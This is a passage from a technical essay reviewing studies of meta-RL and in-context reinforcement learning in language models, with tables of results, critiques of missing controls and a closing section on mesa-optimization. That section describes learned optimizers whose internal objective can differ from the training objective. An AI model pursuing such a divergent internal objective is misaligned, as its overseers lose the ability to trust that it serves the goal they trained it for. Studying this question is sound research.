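return = reward from here to the end of this episode + γ × reward of the next episode + γ² × reward of the one after

The researchers set γ to 0.6 and the reward for a success to 10. If the first episode fails and the second succeeds, the actions in the first episode receive credit of up to 6, whereas ordinary RL would give them none. The reflection also gets credit from the next episode's reward, so the model is trained to write useful ones. The value of γ controls how strongly training favours exploration. In the two-button example, trying B first still scores higher than the alternative at 0.6, by 1.27 to 1.18, but scores slightly lower at 0.3.

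For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with several ordinary RL algorithms. The best of these was GiGPO. GiGPO and the meta-learning method both used 24 episodes per task for each update. The table shows cumulative success on new instances of three of the tasks.

| Task | Training | Within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | None, with reflections | 6.4% | 9.8% | 12.1% |
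| | Ordinary RL | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | None, with reflections | 5.5% | 7.2% | 9.8% |
| | Ordinary RL | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | None, with reflections | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| | Ordinary RL | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Ordinary RL greatly raised the success rate, but the rate then rose very little with retries. On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer had somewhat lower first-attempt success than ordinary RL but improved much more with retries. These figures imply that, on Minesweeper, the LaMer model solved about 40% of its first-attempt failures on the second try, compared with about 6% for the model trained with ordinary RL.

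The model trained with ordinary RL was at a disadvantage, though, because it had no record of its earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave it the same memory of attempts and reflections that LaMer has. Its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on Minesweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on Webshop. LaMer was still ahead by 8, 14 and 15 percentage points. So the memory alone does not explain the result, and the training must have changed either how the model uses its memory or how it varies its attempts.

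Variety among attempts could account for part of the slope. Jiang and colleagues measured how much a model's attempts at the same problem differed. The untrained model's attempts varied most, the ordinary RL model's varied least, and LaMer's fell in between. More varied attempts raise cumulative success whether or not the model learns from its failures. A control would give the LaMer model a blank memory on its second attempt, or a reflection from a different board. Without that control, the slope is an upper estimate of how much the model learns from its own attempts. Some evidence suggests that the content of the memory matters. When Jiang and colleagues trained versions that kept only the reflections, success on Minesweeper was 80.5%, against 69.5% for versions that kept only the records of past moves.

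The comparison also lacks a control that isolates the effect of the cross-episode reward. The LaMer model was trained throughout with earlier attempts in its context, while the ordinary RL model never was. The control would be a model trained on the same sequences of attempts as LaMer, but with each episode rewarded only for its own result.

LaMer also did better than ordinary RL on tasks outside its training. On ALFWorld, the researchers trained on four types of chore and tested on two others. In chores that involved cooling an object, ordinary RL reached 58.1% and LaMer 81.0%. In chores that involved two objects, the figures were 36.0% and 50.2%. These results show better transfer, but they aren't broken down by attempt, so they can't show whether LaMer transferred a higher success rate at the first attempt or a larger gain from retrying. LaMer can raise the first-attempt rate without producing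 much gain from retries. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the Sokoban experiment with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, LaMer's success rate at the first attempt was 17.6%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary RL, but it rose only 2.7 points after two retries.

### ORBIT: games that the model has never played

If training has produced a general ability to adapt, that ability should also work in games whose rules differ from those of the training games. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* with a method named ORBIT. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed but hidden habits. They then tested it on Maze and Mastermind. In Maze, the agent sees only the squares next to it and has nine moves per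 episode. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per episode to find a hidden three-digit code, and is told after each guess how many digits are right.

Each trial had three episodes of the same task. The whole record stayed in the context, with no separate reflection step. The reward for a trial was the number of successful episodes. As in Golubev and colleagues' training, the algorithm compared several attempts at the same task, but here each of the four attempts was a whole trial. A high reward therefore reinforced even the moves in failed episodes.

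The comparison model had ordinary RL on the same five games, with a reward for each episode separately. These are the success rates in the third episode of the unfamiliar games:

| Game | Before RL | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Lin and colleagues measured success in each episode separately, so their curves do not rise automatically as cumulative ones do. ORBIT's success rate rose with each episode in both games. The model trained with ordinary RL did somewhat better than the untrained model in early episodes, then levelled off or got worse. Averaged over the two games, a version of ORBIT with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a 2025 OpenAI model that was presumably far larger.

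This is stronger evidence for the meta-learning claim than LaMer's. The model could not have practised Maze or Mastermind during this RL, so whatever it gained had to carry over to games with different rules. The Mastermind result is especially hard to explain as a higher overall level of play, since ordinary RL on the same training games did not improve Mastermind at all. In Maze, however, ordinary RL accounts for 23 of the 33 points that ORBIT gained in the third episode. With 256 test mazes, the remaining 10 points are a little more than twice their standard error, which does not include variation between training runs.

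The measurements of exploration are also less one-sided than the headline result. After failing in a maze once, the untrained model visited 1.64 new squares on average in its next episode. The model with ordinary RL visited 4.11 and the ORBIT model 4.69. Ordinary single-episode training thus produced most of the increase in this measure. (The three models failed in different mazes, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.)

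Some of the slope may come from recall. Since the Mastermind code stays the same for the whole trial, a model that finds it in the first episode can repeat it in the next two. This is a useful kind of adaptation, but it demands less than working out the code from clues spread over several failed episodes. Success rates for only the trials that began with a failed episode would show how much each contributed.

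Like LaMer, ORBIT doesn't isolate the effect of the summed reward. Its ordinary RL model had trained on single episodes, so it might have got worse only because a context with several was unfamiliar. A control trained on the same three-episode contexts, with a separate reward for each episode, would settle whether the summed reward mattered. Lin and colleagues also compared models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights and found that size helped most in the third episode. Those figures are a best case, because they come from the point in each model's training with the highest third-episode success on the test games.

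### MAGE: a partial version of the missing control

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed the reward again. In their method, each episode earns its improvement over the episode before. The intermediate terms cancel when one adds them up:

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Without discounting, the earlier episodes cancel out of the sum and only the last one counts, so the agent can use the early ones to probe without lowering its total. The researchers also discount later episodes, which makes the cancellation inexact. They trained Qwen3-4B on three of the LaMer tasks and on tic-tac-toe and a small form of poker, both played against opponents with different styles. In Webshop, cumulative success rose from 66.4% after the first episode to 100% by the fifth.

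To test the effect of the cross-episode reward, Yang and colleagues kept the multi-episode set-up but rewarded each episode only for its own result. Models trained this way still improved over successive attempts, but ended with lower average success than those trained with the MAGE reward. Training with several attempts in the context therefore seems to produce some of this improvement without any reward for later success, and the cross-episode reward adds to it. Because the measure was again cumulative, varied attempts could account for part of the improvement in either case.

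Yang and colleagues' tests also weaken the case for LaMer. On Webshop, LaMer ended at 70.3% and ordinary RL at 79.7%, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found LaMer ahead. LaMer was also slightly behind on Sokoban. The set-ups differed; for example, Yang and colleagues used Qwen3's thinking mode, which Jiang and colleagues had switched off. The size of LaMer's advantage evidently depends on details that neither study isolates.

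### Greedy agents before and after RL

Schmied and colleagues studied how language models use rewards in their context, and whether RL changes this. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, bandit problems described as a room with coloured buttons. The model could press a button 50 times, and the context listed every earlier choice and its reward.

Before RL, the models settled too early on the best button they had found so far. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average, and the larger ones tried 65%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever it had pressed most often, even if that button gave low rewards. When the largest model was asked to apply a standard method that gives credit to little-tried options, it did the calculation correctly 87% of the time, but it often didn't act on the result. In 58% of all cases it calculated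 correctly but pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, and in only 21% did it calculate correctly and press the button that scored highest. In the 2026 version of the paper, Schmied and colleagues report the same tendencies in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

They then trained the two smaller models with RL on a pool of 512 such problems. They call this RL fine-tuning rather than meta-RL, but it fits the meta-RL objective well because the problem varies, the rewards stay in the history and the training score adds up over all 50 presses. They treat those 50 presses as one episode, whereas Duan and colleagues, working on the same kind of problem, counted each pull of an arm as a separate episode within a longer trial.

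RL reduced both models' regret, the reward they lose compared with always pressing the best button. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the context contained up to ten repetitions of one choice, this model made that choice again 35% of the time, down from 70% before RL. A training bonus for pressing untried buttons further raised the share of buttons tried, from 50% to 70%. The trained models still explored less well than the standard bandit method.

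The lower regret has to come mainly from what the model does as the history grows, either because it explores more or because it uses the rewards better. A better first press can hardly explain it, since the best button differs from problem to problem and training cannot teach the model which one to press first. An increase in readable answers may also have contributed a little, because the program pressed a random button whenever it could not read the model's choice, and training penalized unreadable answers.

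Other results in the study suggest that the models had much of the underlying ability before RL. When the researchers made the models try every button once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as the standard method, even without RL. It could already choose well from a full set of results but did not habitually collect them. After training on examples of the standard method's choices, the smallest model had about as little regret as that method. A model can thus acquire this kind of adaptation either from RL or by copying an agent that adapts, and we cannot tell which from its later behaviour.

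The study has no control in which the model trains on the same problems with false rewards in its history. A model trained that way could learn to write valid answers and try more buttons, but it could not learn to prefer the buttons that give higher rewards. The difference in regret between this model and the normally trained one would measure how much of the improvement comes from using the rewards.

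## Whether the adaptation is a reinforcement learning algorithm

"Reinforcement learning" (RL) refers to both a problem and a family of methods for solving it. The problem is to collect as much reward as possible without knowing in advance which actions bring it. An RL algorithm changes behaviour according to the rewards that earlier behaviour received. Someone can face the problem without using such an algorithm. For example, a chess player whose income depends on winning may play entirely from memorized openings. A coding agent that has to pass tests also faces an RL problem, but it may or may not use an RL algorithm to solve it.

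The RL-algorithm claim is about the method. Researchers usually discuss it under the name "in-context reinforcement learning", which covers three claims of different strength:

- **Weak version:** the model's behaviour improves as its context fills up with earlier attempts and their rewards.
- **Middle version:** the improvement depends on the values of the rewards, so false rewards would reduce or reverse it.
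- **Strong version:** the network estimates how much reward each action will bring, compares the estimate with the reward that arrives, and corrects the estimate by some part of the difference.

The weak version does not establish that the adaptation is an RL algorithm, because a model could improve by reading its earlier attempts and ignoring the scores. The claim requires at least the middle version, but not the strong one, which describes only one family of RL algorithms.

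### Three ways to play a two-armed bandit

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2, but the agent does not know which is which. If it chooses the better arm with probability p, its expected reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. On the first pull the agent can only guess, so its expected reward is 0.5.

The simplest way to adapt is to repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that was not. An agent on the better arm then stays there with probability 0.8, and an agent on the worse arm leaves it with probability 0.8. From the second pull onwards, p stays at 0.8 and the expected reward stays at 0.68, because the agent remembers only its last pull.

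An agent that counts evidence does better. A win on arm A or a loss on arm B multiplies the odds that A is the better arm by four. The agent counts the results that favour each arm, chooses the arm with more and guesses if there is a tie. Each result favours the better arm with probability 0.8, so after three pulls the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. The expected reward is about 0.74 on the fourth pull and 0.77 on the sixth, and it approaches 0.8.

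An agent can also keep an estimate of each arm's value, starting at 0.5. After each pull it computes the prediction error, which is the reward minus the estimate, and moves the estimate part of the way:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (reward − old estimate)

If arm A gives a reward twice in a row, its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.68. The second step is smaller because the second reward is closer to the estimate. If the next pull gives no reward, the estimate falls to about 0.54. This is still above B's 0.5, so the agent stays with A, whereas an agent that remembered only its last pull would have switched.

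The table shows the expected reward on the fourth pull when the agent sees its true rewards, random ones, or reversed ones in which every win appears as a loss. The last row is for an agent that ignores rewards and copies one of its earlier choices.

| Method | True rewards | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a win, switch after a loss | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Count the evidence for each arm | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
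| Update value estimates | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Copy an earlier choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first three methods all adapt, and they satisfy the middle version because reversing the rewards makes them choose the worse arm. In the RL-algorithm claim, an RL algorithm is anything that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so all three qualify. Under a narrower definition that requires values and prediction errors, only the agent that updates value estimates would qualify. Performance may not be enough to tell the methods apart, since two of them earn the same on the fourth pull.

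In a bandit task, a list of past pulls without the payouts contains no information about which arm is better, so any improvement has to come from the rewards. Many tests of language models lack this property. When the attempts are computer programs, for example, an old attempt may help the model even without a score.

### Song and colleagues' duck test

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for in-context RL in ordinary language models. In its set-up, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score and tries again. All of its earlier attempts stay in the context, as far as space allows, with the word "Reward" before each score. The prompt also contains an instruction, which in one variant alternates between asking for a response completely different from all the earlier ones and asking for one that earns a higher reward. In the other variant,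 the model chooses between the two.

Song and colleagues call their argument a duck test, after the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. They list several behaviors one would expect of an RL algorithm: rewards rise, the model balances exploring with exploiting, and performance improves as the context grows but gets worse when the context is short or the rewards are missing.

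One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After 50 attempts per problem, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of 100 problems at least once with the alternating instructions, and 84% when it chose for itself. Independent attempts solved 49%, with the best one picked by a program that knew the rules. GPT-4.1 also produced the rewards, by judging after each step whether 24 was still reachable, so the rewards contained no outside information about the answer. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments scored out of 100, GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88, compared with 75 for independent attempts and 83 for a method in which the model criticizes its own work in words.

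These results support the weak version. To test whether the rewards mattered, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero in one condition. In another, they showed no rewards and asked only for different responses. Performance dropped in both, although they plot the drops without giving numbers. They emphasize the second comparison most because it suggests that the gain does not come merely from producing varied attempts and keeping the best.

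Neither comparison isolates the use of reward values. A model that does worse when every score is zero is responding to the scores, but it may not be using the differences between them to separate good attempts from bad ones. The other condition removed both the rewards and the request to aim for higher ones. A cleaner control would keep the instructions and shuffle the true scores among the attempts.

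The results of an experiment on unseen text are harder to explain without rewards. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model's version recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, and two methods based on self-criticism reached 0.45 and 0.46. With the rewards in its context, the model reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. It could not have memorized the abstracts, so it seems to have used the scores to identify good guesses. However, the measure does not penalize extra words, so a model could also improve by writing longer abstracts each round. Testing with shuffled scores would have helped distinguish these explanations here too.

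They also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B as it processed creative-writing attempts that they had randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10. A transformer's attention heads determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. Of 2,048 heads, 597 gave significantly more or less attention to an attempt depending on its reward label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The quality of the writing cannot explain this difference, because the labels were random. The result shows that the labels affect the network's attention, but not how much they change its output.

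### False rewards with little effect

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the missing control and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They too showed models their own earlier attempts, each followed by a score, which for programming tasks was the share of tests the program passed. They then compared true scores with reversed scores, random scores and no scores.

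In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B built up its own record over 50 attempts at programming problems or 10 episodes of ScienceWorld. It did clearly better than the same model with an empty context. With random scores or none, it improved about as much as with true ones. With reversed scores, it did slightly worse on the programming tasks, but still much better than with no context. Reversed scores would have made an agent that repeats wins and switches after losses do worse than guessing.

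Statistical tests found no significant difference between true scores and random or missing ones, but true scores could still have a useful benefit. On one set of programming problems, the 95% confidence interval for their benefit over no scores ran from −5.6 to +13.0 percentage points. The tests also left out the reversed scores, which had produced the visible difference.

In the second experiment, the record was the same in every condition, with five earlier attempts at each problem and only the scores changed. Kwon and colleagues tested six models on 30 problems from each of two programming benchmarks, which gives 360 pairs of a problem and a model. They sorted the pairs as follows:

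| Category | Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | True scores do worse than an empty context | 213 (59.2%) |
| Reward-agnostic | True scores beat an empty context but not both random and reversed scores | 133 (36.9%) |
| Reward-sensitive | True scores beat an empty context, random scores and reversed scores | 14 (3.9%) |

The figure of 14 out of 360, which looks very damaging to the middle version, depends heavily on how the rules treat ties. If a model passes every test with true, random and reversed scores alike, the pair counts as reward-agnostic, even though no scores could have improved the result. The stated rules also don't cover pairs in which the model does exactly as well with true scores as with an empty context. Since the three categories add up to 360, any such pairs must be in one of them, presumably "no improvement".

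Only 14 of the 147 pairs that improved were reward-sensitive, which suggests that ties were common. If the scores had no effect and ties never occurred, true scores would come out highest of the three conditions by luck in at least a third of these pairs, or about 49. The actual count was far lower, so either true scores did active harm, which the other results give little reason to believe, or many pairs were exact ties. The experiment therefore does not show 133 cases in which rewards could have mattered and did not. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same sorting to the first experiment, half of the improvements on one of the programming benchmarks were reward-sensitive.

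Their measurements of copying do not have this problem. They put ten attempts in the context of Qwen-3.5-9B and calculated how much including each attempt raised its probability. For the worst attempt, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.416 with no scores shown, by 0.360 with its true low score, and by 0.474 when a false label made it the best. For the best attempt, it rose by 0.162 with no scores, by 0.173 with its true high score, and by 0.145 when a false label made it the worst. The scores changed the probabilities in the direction that RL would predict, but these changes were small compared with the effect of showing the attempt.

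Kwon and colleagues put the effect of reward at 14% of the effect of presence, based on the largest change from the no-score condition, 0.058. The difference between a true and a false label is 0.114, or about 27% of the effect of presence, which seems a better measure of how far reward values can move the model. Even so, the model made its worst attempt more probable after seeing that it had failed, which would be unlikely if it were copying mainly because of reward. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the share of new programs that matched one in the context from 30.5% to only about 27%, compared with 16.3% without the record.

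### Model size and prompts

Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and mid-range commercial models, and note that models above 100 billion weights remain untested. Among the models tested, the stronger ones gained more from the record but were no more sensitive to reward. GPT-5-mini improved on 23 of 30 problems on one benchmark, but only one of those 23 was reward-sensitive. This is some evidence that model size doesn't explain the weak sensitivity to reward, although strong models are also most likely to tie at a perfect score.

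The prompts differed more. Song and colleagues told their models to aim for a higher reward. The basic programming prompt in the other study mentioned the earlier success rates but asked only for the code. On ScienceWorld, however, Kwon and colleagues told the model to imitate high-scoring behaviour and avoid low-scoring behaviour, and reversing the numbers still made no clear difference. But when they replaced the numbers with four phrases running from "failure" to "success", the model did noticeably worse with reversed rewards than with true ones. So part of the insensitivity may come from difficulty with numbers.

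Writing a short thought before its program also apparently helped Qwen-3.5-9B prefer good attempts. With the thought, it reproduced the best attempt in 5.7% of its answers and the worst in 1.3%. Without it, the figures were 3.0% and 2.5%. However, the model may have judged the code itself instead of using the scores. Repeating the test with false scores would distinguish these explanations.

Both studies used ScienceWorld, but the conditions were hardly comparable. Song and colleagues gave the model the points earned by each action, which showed which steps had helped. Kwon and colleagues gave only one total per episode. Their smaller model also averaged below zero in the fixed-record tests on these tasks, because serious mistakes subtracted up to 100 points. With so few good episodes, even true scores could identify little worth repeating.

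### When the record says little without the rewards

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's earlier attempts help it less when their rewards are left out. The model has to name the category of a bank customer's message, such as "declined transfer", without seeing the list of 77 categories. After each answer it is told only whether it was right, and then it gets a different message. Researchers call this a contextual bandit because each episode has one action and the best action depends on the input.

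When the context held every earlier answer with its feedback, the models learned very little. Monea and colleagues got much better results by keeping only the correct answers and showing the model a random tenth of them each time. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Across models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones generally reached higher accuracy.

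It is debatable who is doing the RL in this arrangement. A program outside the model throws away the failures, and the model then sees a list of correct examples, as in ordinary few-shot prompting. Taken together, the program and the model form an RL algorithm, because rewarded answers become more likely. The model's own part could be plain in-context learning from demonstrations. (Kwon and colleagues likewise found that their model did better when a program chose the highest-scoring attempts for its context than when it chose the lowest.)

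To see what the model itself does with rewards, we need the runs in which it saw both right and wrong answers. This table shows the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in the variant that samples a tenth of the record:

| Feedback in the context | Bank messages, 77 categories | General requests, 150 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (start) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Only correct answers kept | 66.0% | 81.4% |
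| All answers, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All answers, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All answers, reversed feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |

True feedback beat reversed feedback by 17.6 and 13.4 points, so the middle version holds for this model on these tasks. Monea and colleagues describe the gains without true feedback as negligible, but accuracy rose by 11 to 20 points in their own figures, so some of the improvement came from the model reading the messages and its own earlier answers. On the general requests, reversed feedback worked slightly better than no feedback, which is unexpected for an RL algorithm.

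They also replaced the category names with arbitrary codes. When they kept only correct answers, Llama's accuracy on the general requests rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. With no reward signal, it did not rise. This version is like the bandit, since a list of messages with arbitrary codes gives no information about which codes are right.

I think this difference between tasks explains much of the conflict, and more of it than model size does, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights is no larger than the models that ignored rewards in programming. A failed program still shows the form of a solution and may contain most of the right code, and a good model can often find what is wrong with it without the score. In Schmied and colleagues' problems with coloured buttons, only the rewards distinguished one button from another, and RL made the models better at using those rewards.

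The Django agent is closer to the programming case. Its test report described the missing error, so the agent could use that description without treating the failure as a reward. An experimenter could test the effect of each by giving the agent only the word "failed", or by keeping the full report and changing its verdict to "passed". If the second patch depended on the description and hardly on the verdict, the agent would be adapting to evidence about the bug without running anything much like an RL algorithm.

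### Looking for prediction errors inside the network

The strong version is a claim about internal computation, so researchers have to look at activations. They usually look for temporal-difference learning, which extends the prediction errors of the bandit example to tasks with several steps. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. When it receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, the error is

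δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and γ discounts later rewards, as in LaMer. The agent then adds a fraction of δ to Q(s, a). An action that leads to a promising state thus gains value before any reward arrives.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) searched for such quantities in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. In the main task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose left or right again and received a reward. Each run had 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven. The model learned to earn well above chance, but the 8-billion-weight version did not. A Q-learning algorithm (a standard method that uses the formula above) fitted the larger model's choices better than a learner that counts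 only immediate reward, and far better than a rule that repeats frequent choices.

A single number in a network's activations may help represent many things at once. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a larger set. They then compared each feature with the errors δ that their Q-learning algorithm produced on the same sequence of choices. The best match, in the 34th of 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58, so the two share about a third of their variance. This feature jumped when a reward or a new state was unexpected.

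They also changed the feature to see whether the model depended on it. Setting it to zero before each choice made the model earn less and behave less like Q-learning. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero did not make the model behave less like Q-learning. Forcing the first feature to a large negative value weakened the signals for Q-values and errors in later layers.

In another task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. Its predictions were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so reward values mattered there too. Removing four features that correlated strongly with the error reduced accuracy, while removing weakly correlated ones hardly reduced it. Similar features appeared in a task without rewards, where the model predicted the next stop on a random walk through a network of points.

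This is the most direct evidence for the strong version, because it links the model's choices to a particular internal quantity. It does not establish the whole algorithm, since Demircan and colleagues note that they did not trace how the network computes the error or updates its values. The control was also weak, because the least correlated feature may do nothing important in the task. Removing features that are equally active but unrelated to reward would be a better test. The results come from one model, with autoencoders trained separately for each task.

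A correlation with prediction errors can also arise in an agent that does not learn from them. The bandit agent that counts evidence is an example. Before its first pull, it expects a reward of 0.5. A win raises its confidence in the arm from 50% to 80%, and a second win raises it to 94%. The prediction errors for the two wins are 0.5 and 0.32, and the changes in confidence are 30 and 14 points. Both are large after a surprise and shrink as the agent becomes sure, so a researcher looking for an error signal could mistake its changes in confidence for one.

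### What a transformer could run, and what training can produce

Whether a transformer is able to carry out temporal-difference learning is a mathematical question, and the answer is yes. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified transformer whose context lists, for each state, a description of that state, the discounted average of the states that follow, and the reward. A final entry asks for the value of one state. With a particular setting of the weights, each layer performs one round of updates:

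new estimate = old estimate + (reward + γ × estimate for the next state − old estimate)

Suppose that two states alternate, that leaving state 1 gives a reward of 0 and leaving state 2 gives a reward of 1, and that γ is 0.5. Both estimates start at 0. After one layer they are 0 and 1, after two layers 0.5 and 1, and after four layers 0.625 and 1.25. They approach the true values, 0.667 and 1.333, as the number of layers grows.

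In this construction, the learning happens from layer to layer during a single pass over the context. When the context gets longer, the network recomputes the whole sequence of updates from the start, rather than adjusting a running estimate after each action. An experimenter who expected a stored value to change slowly over an episode might therefore overlook a model using this algorithm.

Wang and colleagues also prove that these weights are among the best possible solutions to the training problem they consider, which is some reason to think training could find them. In earlier work, small models had learned such weights through training. But the proof covers only predicting values, not choosing actions, and it omits a standard part of the attention calculation. Other weights might do equally well using a different method. The result shows that a language model could contain this algorithm,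 but not whether any does.

Designers can also train a model directly to imitate an RL algorithm. In Algorithm Distillation, introduced by Laskin and colleagues in 2022, they first run an ordinary RL algorithm on many tasks and save its complete learning histories, from the early, poor episodes to the late, good ones. They then train a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. To predict well, it has to reproduce how the original algorithm improves. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improves by trial and error on new tasks, including bandit problems whose best arms are the opposite of those in training. Wang and colleagues remark that it is hardly surprising when a network trained to behave like an RL algorithm does so.

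In Algorithm Distillation, the outer loop is imitation and its training score includes no reward, yet the inner loop behaves like RL. A language model's pre-training is also a form of imitation, so it could in principle produce in-context RL if the training text contained enough records of people or programs learning from rewards.

When both loops involve RL, they can use different algorithms. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues showed this in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, which proposes that the brain has a similar pair of loops. They trained a recurrent network with a model-free algorithm, one that learns which actions lead to reward without learning how the environment works. In one two-step task, choosing left usually led to one state and choosing right to another. Suppose a player chooses left, lands by chance in the state that usually follows right, and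 gets a reward there. A model-free learner will tend to choose left again, but a learner that knows where each choice usually leads will choose right. With its weights frozen, the trained network behaved like the second learner.

### The inner loop as Bayesian updating

Several papers reason by elimination that the inner loop must be RL. Both Song and colleagues and Wang and colleagues point out that agents trained by methods such as Algorithm Distillation improve on tasks very different from their training tasks, so they cannot have memorized the answers. They conclude that the only plausible explanation is an RL algorithm running inside the network. The bandit agent that counts evidence suggests another possibility. Like Demski's weather forecaster, it revises its starting belief about the task by Bayes' rule:

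P(task | history) ∝ P(task) × P(history | task)

The agent then chooses the action that looks best under the revised belief. A reward is just another observation, like a test report. If the starting belief covers a wide enough range of tasks, the agent can also learn tasks that it never saw in training.

For agents trained by meta-RL, this description follows from the training objective. An agent scores highest if, after every history, it takes the action with the greatest expected total reward over all the tasks that could have produced that history. A Bayesian agent does this if its starting belief matches the distribution of training tasks. Successful meta-RL should therefore produce behaviour close to this ideal, whatever the network computes internally. On ten-armed bandits, Duan and colleagues' network performed about as well as the Gittins index, which is a Bayesian method.

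The Bayesian description also helps explain the results on false rewards. If a document lists ten similar programs, the next item is probably another similar program, whatever numbers appear beside the first ten. A model that learned to predict this in pre-training will copy its failures. An instruction to aim for higher rewards, or the word "failure" in place of a number, may be clearer evidence than numerical rewards that this is a different kind of document. One could test this conjecture by measuring how each instruction changes the effect of reversed rewards.

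"Bayesian" and "RL algorithm" can both describe the same agent, at least approximately. The Bayesian description specifies the best behaviour for a set of possible tasks, and an algorithm that updates value estimates may come close to that behaviour. The two can differ when the task changes in a way that the Bayesian agent's starting belief does not allow for. Suppose the two arms of the bandit swap after 20 pulls of the better one, 16 of which paid. An agent that counts evidence and assumes the arms never swap needs about 20 more pulls on average before the evidence balances out. An agent that updates its estimates by a fifth of the error needs only about four before its estimate for that arm falls below 0.5. A Bayesian agent that expected occasional swaps would also adjust quickly, so an experimenter would need to vary how often the arms swap in training and see whether the trained model's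 speed of adjustment changes to match.

Demircan and colleagues changed the rewards or the layout halfway through some of their runs, and the feature they had found responded. However, they compared Llama's choices only with Q-learning, with a learner driven by immediate reward, and with a rule that repeats earlier choices. They did not test a Bayesian learner, so Q-learning's better fit is not evidence against one.

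## Mesa-optimization: whether the model pursues an internal objective

An agent can learn from rewards without comparing its options. For example, the bandit player that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss keeps no score for either arm. The internal-objective claim is true only if the model selects among possible outputs or plans by how well they score on an objective represented inside it.

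Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the idea of mesa-optimization, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for a way to do so. An image classifier generally isn't one either, because the search happened during training and the finished network just computes a label. A program that generates delivery routes and keeps the shortest is an optimizer, even if its map is so out of date that all its routes are bad.

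*Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the term "mesa-optimization" as a counterpart to "meta-optimization", with "meta" meaning above and "mesa" meaning below. A meta-optimizer works one level above training, for example by tuning the training algorithm, and its task is optimization. Mesa-optimization happens one level below, when training on some other task produces a network that runs an optimization process because doing so helps with that task. The mesa-optimizer is the trained network, not a second agent inside it.

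A footnote in the same paper connects meta-RL to mesa-optimization by citing Duan and colleagues' work on RL² as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Duan and colleagues' evidence was about rewards and path lengths. The 2019 definition rules out judging a system by its inputs and outputs, so under that definition such results cannot show that a network is searching, or that every agent trained by meta-RL is a mesa-optimizer.

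### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a base objective, a mesa-objective and a behavioural objective. A coding agent can illustrate the first two. Its base objective might be to pass a set of hidden tests. Suppose the trained model chooses among patches by estimating whether each one will pass the tests it can see. That estimate is its mesa-objective. No programmer wrote it, and training kept it because patches chosen this way tended to score well. Once training ends, the base objective no longer influences what the model writes.

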